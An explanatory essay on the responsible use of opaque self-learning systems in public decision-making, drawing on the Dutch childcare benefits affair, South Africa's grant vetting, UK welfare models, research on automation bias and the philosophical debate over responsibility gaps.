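# Responsible use of opaque self-learning systems in political decisions

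## What is a self-learning system, and why can its users not follow its reasoning?

A self-learning system is a computer system that derives its decision rule from data through a training procedure, rather than using a rule written by a person. Public bodies use such systems to choose which benefit claims to check, to rank reports of child neglect and to answer questions about regulations. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people who use them or live with the results cannot follow how they get from input to output. A caseworker may see only a score beside a person's name, and that person may not know the score exists.

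Opacity becomes a political matter when a system's output feeds into a decision that someone makes with public authority or as a citizen. People ordinarily expect whoever makes a public decision to be able to explain why they chose one option over another. If an official acts on a recommendation whose basis nobody in their office can trace, it is no longer obvious what the official owes the people affected or what those people may demand. The answers depend largely on how the systems work and on who cannot follow their reasoning.

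### From past cases to a decision rule

For example, a benefits office wants to know which incoming claims contain errors. It lacks the staff to check them all, and nobody has managed to write a reliable test for a wrong claim. But the office has an archive of claims that its staff checked in earlier years.

Training starts from that archive. Each old claim becomes a row of facts, such as income, household size and time at the present address, which the textbook chapter *Classification* writes as x. Each row also has a label, y, which is 1 if the claim turned out to be wrong and 0 if it was in order. Rotterdam used a system of this kind from 2017 to 2021 to pick welfare recipients for investigation. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by the journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that its labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", and PS News (2023) reports that they came from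 12,707 past investigations.

A label may record a fact about the claim or only a caseworker's opinion of it. Amsterdam, which later built a similar model, admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Another chapter of the same textbook, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguishes software that predicts an outcome from software that copies earlier human judgements. It adds that many attempts to predict an outcome actually copy human judgements, because when no objective record of the outcome exists, the label has to come from someone's judgement.

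Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a mistake is. A common choice is the squared error, which is (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² when a candidate rule r gives claim i the score r(xᵢ). For a claim that was wrong, a score of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.64, while a score of 0.9 produces a loss of only 0.01. Training searches for the rule with the smallest total loss, Σ(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², over the whole archive. The computer typically begins with a crude rule, adds up the loss, changes the rule so that the total falls, and repeats this until further changes barely reduce it.

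With unlimited data, the best possible score for a claim with facts x would be r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of wrong claims among all claims with exactly those facts. A clerk could look it up in a table. But thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion combinations, and no archive covers more than a small fraction of them. The training procedure has to estimate the missing scores from claims that are similar in some respects and different in others. This is partly why a learned rule is hard to follow, since an official often can't point to an earlier case with the same facts.

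To turn a score into a decision, the office needs a threshold. Amsterdam sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator; Rotterdam ranked every recipient and took the top tenth, on average about 1,000 people. *Classification* shows that the best threshold for an ideal score is one half when a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, and that it rises as false alarms become more harmful. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also chooses which mistakes to accept.

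### The benefits office in numbers

Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong. The model flags 1,000 for review, and 300 of those are wrong. It has therefore flagged 700 correct claims and missed 200 wrong ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

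The model sends 700 people through a review they did not need and misses 200 wrong claims. How good this looks depends on which total we divide by. The model finds 300 of the 500 wrong claims, or 60% (the recall). Only 30% of the claims it flags are wrong (the precision), so seven in ten reviews are needless. It also flags 700 of the 9,500 claims that were in order, a false positive rate of about 7.4%. All these figures are accurate, so a minister could quote the recall to defend the model and a claimants' association could quote the precision to criticise it.

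Overall accuracy is the least helpful figure. The model sorts 9,100 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 91%, but because wrong claims are rare, a rule that never flagged anybody would score 95% and be useless. Random selection is a better comparison. About 50 of 1,000 claims drawn at random would be wrong, so the model does six times as well as chance. That figure is generous to the technology, since Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50% better than random selection.

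Reviewers see the 700 needless reviews in the table because they carry them out, but the office can find the 200 misses only by also checking some of the 9,000 claims that the model let through. A random sample of 450 of those claims would turn up about ten misses.

### Written rules, trees and language models

In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that in 41% of them, the conclusions were broader than the system studied could support. The label "AI" covers systems that differ greatly in what an outsider can inspect.

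At one end of the range, systems apply rules that a person wrote and a programmer put into software. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read the rule, object to it and check whether the office applied it correctly. Its effects are harder to foresee. It may exclude women on maternity leave, for example, even though its text doesn't mention them. And when a few thousand rules interact, they can become too complex for anyone to understand, even without machine learning.

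Some learned rules are still readable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. A logistic regression adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. An auditor can look up each weight and see which facts raise the score.

Rotterdam's model was harder to read. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of at most nine questions, such as whether the person is female. Each answer determined the next question, until the person reached an end point with a number. The trees drew on 315 facts about each person, and each new tree was fitted to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. The program combined the 500 numbers and scaled the result to a score between 0 and 1. Each of the up to 4,500 questions is easy to understand, but none explains the score on its own, because the same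 fact could raise the number in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the other answers.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is even harder to follow. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and the office then tells it in ordinary language what to do. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These models produce their output by sampling from probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The office usually plays no part in the training and may know little about what the training data contained. A language model will also give a fluent explanation on request, but as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, that explanation is not guaranteed to match the process that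 produced the answer. Newer "agentic" systems give such a model access to databases and other tools and let it carry out a series of steps. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction.

Systems also differ in whether they keep learning while in use. A scoring model that is fixed after training gives the same claim the same score in January and in June. A model that keeps learning changes its rule based on the outcomes of new cases, so an unchanged claim may get a different score in June. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the case in which users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A caseworker who had learned when to distrust the old version then has to learn this again for the new one.

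A fixed rule becomes outdated as the population changes, but a system that keeps learning can go wrong in a way that is hard to notice. *Soul of a new machine*, a study of self-learning algorithms in public administration, warns that such systems can end up confirming their own biased output. This could happen in the benefits office without anyone intending it. If new labels come only from reviewed claims, the 200 misses never enter the archive as errors, and the next version of the model is not trained to catch others like them.

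### Who cannot follow what

Opacity is always relative to a person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. Humphreys added a stricter condition, essential opacity, which applies when the person could not come to know all of this within the limits of human time, money and computing power.

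The reason the knowledge is missing also matters. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates the three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016, and her main point that each calls for a different remedy.

The first source of opacity is secrecy, where a company or public body does not disclose how a system works. Citizens are affected most, but caseworkers often know no more than they do, and a minister may have only the access that the contract allows. Secrecy does not affect the vendor that built the system, unless it built on another company's language model. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for the position of a person who receives a result without learning how it was produced, and notes that this is not unique to AI. A written rule that an office refuses to show has the same effect. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity,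 but obtaining it can be slow. Braun and colleagues needed nearly two years to obtain the Rotterdam materials, and Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities they contacted that granted such access.

Lack of technical skill is a different obstacle. Few caseworkers, ministers or claimants could do anything with the Rotterdam model file, but the vendor's engineers could. Training and independent experts help. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that "illiteracy" is too narrow a name for the problem, because practical human limits also get in the way. For example, a caseworker with a degree in statistics and 1,000 flagged files to review will not have time to study the model's 500 decision trees.

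The scale and complexity of a self-learning system make its reasoning hard for everyone to follow, including the vendor. In the Rotterdam inquiry, the journalists had the necessary skill and held the code, the training data and the finished model. To find out how gender affected the score, they still had to experiment on the model from outside. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, ran both through the model and compared the results.

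Researchers disagree about whether governments have to accept this last kind. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats it as a lasting property of large models that better documentation will not remove. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) replies, in effect, that the decision-maker controls how much opacity there is by choosing the algorithm, and that readable models often perform nearly as well. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that a model kept simple tends to fit the majority and neglect minorities and unusual cases. The disagreement is narrower for particular tasks. No readable model can do what a large language model does with free text, but for scoring benefit claims, Amsterdam built a model on 15 facts with a method designed to be explainable, though the model had other problems. An office that buys an opaque system for such a task can be asked why it chose one.

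### Political decisions and the people behind them

An opaque system plays a different role in each kind of political decision. One kind is setting public goals, which means deciding what public power is for, such as whether the benefits office should mainly prevent overpayment or mainly make sure that everyone entitled to benefits receives them. Before a system can be trained, someone must turn such a goal into a target that a computer can predict.

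Choosing how to reach a goal takes the goal as given. *Soul of a new machine* mentions models of livestock disease that recommend closing off one farm, closing off a region or destroying the animals there. A ministry that follows such a recommendation is choosing a policy.

Caseworkers routinely apply rules to named individuals. Administrative law in most democracies requires the authority to give the individual reasons for the decision when the consequences are serious.

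Voting is also a political decision, although voters hold no office and give no formal reasons. A voter uses a self-learning system when, for example, they ask a chatbot to compare the parties' plans for benefits.

Responsibility for any of these can be prospective or retrospective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses the first term for the duties that come with a role and the second for the praise or blame that follows conduct. The word "responsibility" entered modern European languages only in the late eighteenth century, in debates about representative government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a common view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they were aware that their conduct was likely to lead to it, or at least could and should have been.

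Answerability is narrower. It is the duty to give one's own reasons for a decision when asked. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from blame, which applies only if the answer neither justifies nor excuses what the person did. Not all philosophers use the word this way, but the distinction is useful because an official may owe an answer long before anyone has established a fault.

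Accountability also requires an audience with some power. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no forum has to examine it. A well-documented algorithm does not meet it either, because Bovens defines the actor as a person or an organisation. In the benefits office, the actors are the caseworker, the managers above and the agency itself.

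## What happens when officials rely on systems they cannot follow?

The best-documented case of what can go wrong is from the Netherlands, where the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A self-learning risk model helped choose whose applications staff would check. The affair brought down the cabinet in January 2021 and has become the standard warning against opaque algorithms in government. Documents the government has since released show that the model did damage, but that much of the harm came from the rules and routines around it.

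### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who work or study can get back up to 96% of their childcare costs, depending on income. The state pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so a mistake can grow into a large debt before anyone notices. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authorities reclaimed everything a family had received, and stopped all future payments, over mistakes as small as a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. If staff had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the parent was by default also deemed to have acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and could not repay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up.

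From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency ran its risk model every month, shortly before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. The junior finance minister explained the procedure in a letter to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. The agency set the number of checks according to how many staff it had available, so a family's chance of being checked depended partly on staffing that month.

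The model learned from thousands of applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. Over the years, the agency added the results of checks that the model had triggered, along with some applications picked at random. The random ones gave some protection against the self-confirming errors described earlier, but they could not correct faulty labels. The minister admitted that staff wrongly reduced the benefit when a parent's documents did not arrive or the agency failed to record them properly. Such a case could then enter the training data as an example of an incorrect application.

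One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other inputs. The agency had included this input partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. According to the 2021 Tweede Kamer letter, the input became less useful as the model received more correct applications from non-Dutch parents, and the agency dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The data protection authority later ruled that using nationality in this way had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister.

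Removing nationality from the model did not remove every proxy for it. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a follow-up letter, reported that the model had also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long someone has lived in the country. The letter also described an analysis of about 79,000 people whom staff had checked after the model selected them, in which single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Income could also affect the score indirectly, because the model often treated a small personal contribution to childcare costs as a sign of risk, and under the benefit rules the poorest families pay the smallest contributions.

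#### Who knew what

The staff who checked the files knew neither the score nor why a file had been selected. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, because the authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions. When parliament asked for the model itself, the minister replied that it was software that could not simply be turned into readable documents. The ministry instead sent more than seventy documents but could not promise that the set was complete.

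Even the ministry did not know everything the agency had done with the scores. In December 2021 it told parliament that the scores had played no part in a particular kind of fraud investigation within the agency, but four months later it had to correct this. A screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to fraud teams. The agency had also used them to pick addresses for joint inspections with other bodies. The ministry's ignorance had little to do with the mathematics of the model, since somebody could have kept a list of who received the scores.

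While the model was running, the agency evaluated mostly its technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. The minister conceded that nobody had thought enough about its purpose and its output as a whole until late 2019. Yet the deputy ombudsman had questioned the use of nationality as an input as early as 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The agency kept the input for another five years, even though this warning was correct.

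#### How much harm the model caused

The benefits agency studied what happened to people after the model selected them (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of these cases. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 were officially recognised victims of the affair. Amnesty International reports that some 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021, so the model cannot have selected most of the victims.

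The agency then compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that had reached staff in other ways. For childcare, the comparison group consisted of people who simply received a large benefit, which the agency regarded as a risk in itself. The two childcare groups had similar outcomes. Excluding files chosen because the applicants were known victims, 146 of the 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. In both groups, staff often failed to send the reminder that the law required before a benefit could be stopped. In the model's childcare files, 221 parents did not fully answer a request for documents, and staff sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, staff sent one to 14 of 197 such parents.

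This study has several limitations. The agency's own employees read the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The researchers looked only at procedure, so they could not say whether any particular reduction was justified. They also did not examine who was selected for review, which is where the discrimination took place. Even if those selected received no more than a fair share of harsh treatment, the people selected because of their nationality were still wronged.

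The figure of 60 to 70% may also overstate the model's precision, because staff applied the law so strictly that they counted trivial omissions as errors, and some corrections followed from documents that the agency itself had lost. In the childcare sample, the agency gave way in 46 of the 67 cases where someone selected by the model had objected. The model may simply have been good at predicting how strict staff would be.

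Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, doubts that explaining the algorithm would have been enough. She accepts that transparency is worthwhile, but argues that a narrow focus on the algorithm distracts from who holds power over its use and who gets to criticise it. The Dutch figures support this argument. Even if a parent had received a perfect explanation of her risk score, an official could still have taken away her entire benefit over a missing signature.

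#### Who answered for it

The cabinet resigned, the finance minister's department was fined, and the state has been paying ever since. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget for redress at nearly €12 billion, with thousands of objections still unanswered and completion hoped for by the end of 2027. New claims are still succeeding. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a judgment, published in November 2026, in which the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Institutions have answered for the affair, at great cost and many years late, but it is much harder to find an individual who has answered for the decision to include nationality in the model.

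### South Africa's automated vetting

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays R370 a month, little more than half of the official food poverty line. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the vetting in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). People could apply only online, and the system then checked their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. It matched these records against a fixed rule, simple enough for a person to write on a sheet of paper. Although the article's title refers to AI, the system did not learn from past cases.

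Under this crude rule, any deposit in an applicant's account could count as income, even if it was a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Refused applicants also had to appeal online, and the regulations often treated the automated result as final. Caseworkers had little chance to notice that a deposit was a loan, because the process gave them no real part in the decision.

The number of people receiving the grant fell from about 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, although the government had estimated that 18.3 million people belonged to the target group. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process. However, new regulations took effect in the same year, so the total alone does not show how many people lost the grant because of faulty matches. The organisations that took the government to court offered a more direct measure. They told the judges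 that the databases wrongly excluded applicants in 33% of cases and that 99% of appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). If the error rate was anywhere near 33%, the appeal process was not finding the errors.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported from the hearing that one judge asked whether people too poor to buy a mobile phone should have to apply online, while the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Three months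 later the court had not given judgment. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that about 8 million people now receive the grant and that the government has paused its plans for a permanent replacement until the ruling.

The South African case suggests that machine learning is not the only cause of harm. The system applied a readable rule, yet it turned away very large numbers of people before lawyers persuaded a court to strike the rule down.

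### The British test of a review model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model for a task similar to the Dutch model's. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026), the model helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, staff should review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. These reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, can find overpayments, underpayments or possible fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Canada sorts visa applications in a similar way, and Amsterdam tried to do the same with welfare applications.

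Parliament has had some difficulty following developments. In December 2024 a minister stated that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these reviews, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers and stated that the department used no AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". News of the test came four weeks later. Both statements can be true, because a review is officially a check of accuracy and becomes a fraud inquiry only if something looks wrong. But an MP who read the October answer would not have learned that a model was already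 influencing, or would soon influence, whose claims staff examined.

The department has more experience with another model, which it has used since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for advance payments. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the model is about three times as good as a control group at finding high-risk requests. The department has also published an assessment of the model's fairness. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* argues that one such system for advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. Officials told MPs that these models only guide decisions and that publishing too much about them could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

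The worry about fraudsters is reasonable for the exact inputs and weights. It is a poor reason to withhold how many people the model selects, how many of them had done nothing wrong and how those shares vary between groups, since nobody can use such totals to cheat. No figures on harm from the new test have been published yet. The assurance that staff make the decisions was also true in the Netherlands, and the Dutch experience suggests that the figures should cover what happens to people after selection, including delayed payments, lost documents and successful objections.

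### Politicians who consult chatbots

A politician may ask a chatbot for advice without taking the steps that benefit agencies take when they buy their systems, test them and write procedures for their use. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for instance to learn what others had done or whether he should consider the opposite view. His spokesman said that he did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT."

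Her remark is effective but does not settle the matter. Swedes did not vote for the prime minister's friends or speechwriters either, and it is useful for a leader to look for counterarguments before deciding. The difference is that a human adviser can be named, questioned and dismissed. A chatbot's developer has made choices about what counts as a balanced or sensible answer, and a prime minister cannot easily find out what they were. If many politicians use the same few products, those choices could also push them all in the same direction without any of them noticing.

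Records of what officials ask these systems would at least help others to check how they use them. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked why small British companies were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and what several scientific terms meant. The questions were harmless, and readers could see this because the department had kept and released the records.

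Albania went furthest, at least in appearance, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a "minister" in September 2025. Diella was a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, and it would now oversee public procurement and keep it free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so on paper a person still answers for what it does. The title obscures this, because parliament can summon and remove a minister, while Diella is software that other people configure. In announcing it, Rama did not explain who chose the criteria for awarding contracts or who can correct a mistake, which a losing bidder needs to know.

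### Do people check the machine?

In nearly all of these cases, the authorities say that a person makes the final decision. Whether this protects anyone depends on how that person uses the system's output. Researchers have looked for three kinds of failure. People may follow a recommendation despite signs that it is wrong (automation bias), they may follow it only when it agrees with what they already believe, or they may reject good advice.

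#### Following bad advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, whereas they should have followed it more often if people trust machines too much. The result was the same in the first experiment with 605 people, the second with 904, and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

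This is good evidence that officials do not give advice extra weight because it comes from a computer. It does not show that they check advice well, since they might accept too much of it from both sources. A survey scenario also lacks most of what makes checking difficult in an office, such as a backlog, a manager who counts closed files and a steady flow of similar recommendations.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examined whether people notice that a system is unfair. In the study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness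 and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. They worked in banks and personnel departments, not in government, but their task closely resembles that of a caseworker with a ranked list. A reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds of cases.

Language models also make checking harder by giving reasons with their answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group saw advice without errors, while the other saw advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the cases. The first group averaged about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. The study was small, and doctors in an experiment may behave differently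 from officials deciding on benefits. But these doctors were trained experts who knew that such models make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

A little knowledge of AI may even increase over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries who identified aircraft with the help of a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A half-day course might therefore leave caseworkers at the level of knowledge where people trust AI most.

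#### Following advice that confirms a prejudice

More troublingly, participants in the second Dutch school experiment were more inclined to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits affair, then widely reported in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to confirm, and if it is right, the effect may fade as officials forget the affair.

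They also use the affair to illustrate their theory. The ministry's later account makes this doubtful for the risk model, because the staff who checked the files did not see the scores and so could not choose among them. The prejudice had entered earlier, when employees selected the inputs.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just Like I Thought"*, gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and adding an explanation made no difference. This is sensible up to a point, since an experienced officer's judgement is evidence too. But it means the system has the least influence when the officer is mistaken and could learn from it.

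Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found a similar problem in real decisions. Kentucky introduced a rule under which judges should normally release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money bail. Judges could override the recommendation, and they did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. A tool that made the same recommendation for both groups could therefore still lead to different treatment in court, because the discretion meant to correct the algorithm's mistakes had introduced new ones.

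#### Rejecting advice, rightly or wrongly

It is hard to tell when an official is wrong to reject a system's recommendation, because the official may be pursuing an aim that the system ignores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges often departed from the recommendations, for example by showing leniency to young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so this leniency was an error by the algorithm's target, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. The scores did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety, so it is not obvious that following them more strictly would have been better.

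The cleanest test with a real judge comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers provided a risk score in a random half of nearly 1,900 cases and withheld it in the rest. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. With or without the score, the judge generally did better than the score would have done alone. A study of one judge in one county can't settle the question for all courts, but it does show that agencies should not assume a tool that performs well in testing will improve an experienced person's decisions.

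Human checking sometimes works. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child welfare system described earlier to show staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers who took the calls were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculated that, in the same county, the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases led to an investigation, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions.

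These workers had information that the Dutch staff lacked. They saw the score, had heard the caller's story and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a high score made no sense. A person who receives a file without a score, a reason or any other source of information has no comparable way to find the system's mistakes.

Governments have rarely asked for proof that the conditions for effective human oversight exist. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier to introduce a faulty system and later blame the person overseeing it. He would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses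 an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have a chance to examine both.

The Allegheny County studies are a reason not to read Green as saying that oversight always fails. But his test is practical. The Dutch agency could have run it in 2013 by planting some correct applications among the high-risk files and counting how many families lost their benefit anyway.

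## Who is responsible when no one could follow how the decision was reached?

When a public body harms people with an opaque system and no individual answers for it, as happened in the Dutch benefits affair, there are two possible explanations. It may be that nobody met the conditions for blame, because nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Or somebody did meet those conditions and is hiding behind the system, which is called agency laundering. The two cases look the same to a citizen who has lost a benefit, because officials blame the computer in both.

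### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. By using the machine as the manual describes, the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

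Learning machines upset this division, because no manual can list what they will do after they have learned. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between courses of action in the light of them.
2. A learning system's rules change while it is in use, and mistakes are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error.
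3. For some of the resulting harm, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted or prevented what the system did.
4. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

The argument also assumes that the machine itself cannot be responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019) makes the same assumption in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, and few people would hold a benefits model responsible for its decisions.

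A responsibility gap differs from an ordinary accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a gap also requires that a normal human being would have been responsible for doing what the machine did. This is why a wrongly refused benefit, unlike a sandstorm, seems to call for a culprit. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

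### An official who knew that the system was opaque

Suppose the manager of the benefits office described earlier buys its model knowing that nobody, including the vendor, can trace how it arrives at a score. A year later the model flags a woman whose claim is in order. The office suspends her payments while it reviews her claim, and she falls behind on her rent.

The manager did not know that the model would flag this woman, or why, but knew or could easily have found out that about 700 of every 1,000 flagged claims are in order. Whether this satisfies the knowledge condition depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. If they had to foresee who would suffer, a factory owner who poisoned a river would be innocent as long as he could not name the people who would drink from it. The first premise is plausible only if foreseeing the kind of harm and roughly how often it will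 occur is enough, and the manager could foresee both.

The premise about changing rules fits Matthias's own examples better than it fits most benefit offices. He describes lift software in a tall building that has to keep learning because the traffic in the building keeps changing. A scoring model that stays fixed after training is more predictable, because the office can test it on old claims before it affects anyone. The manager still can't control individual scores, because the model is opaque, but does control the threshold, what happens to people above it and whether the office uses the model at all. The woman fell behind with her rent because the office stops payments during a review, and the manager could have changed that rule without understanding how the model works.

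Even if nobody could have predicted the score, someone may still have been able to prevent the harm. In one of Matthias's examples, a system diagnoses lung cancer in regions that have no experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea that an expert should check each diagnosis, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. A benefits office, however, does have people who can check a claim. Matthias concedes in his notes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, and that society sometimes adopts a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is central for a public official, because a large part of the job is deciding which risks other people must bear.

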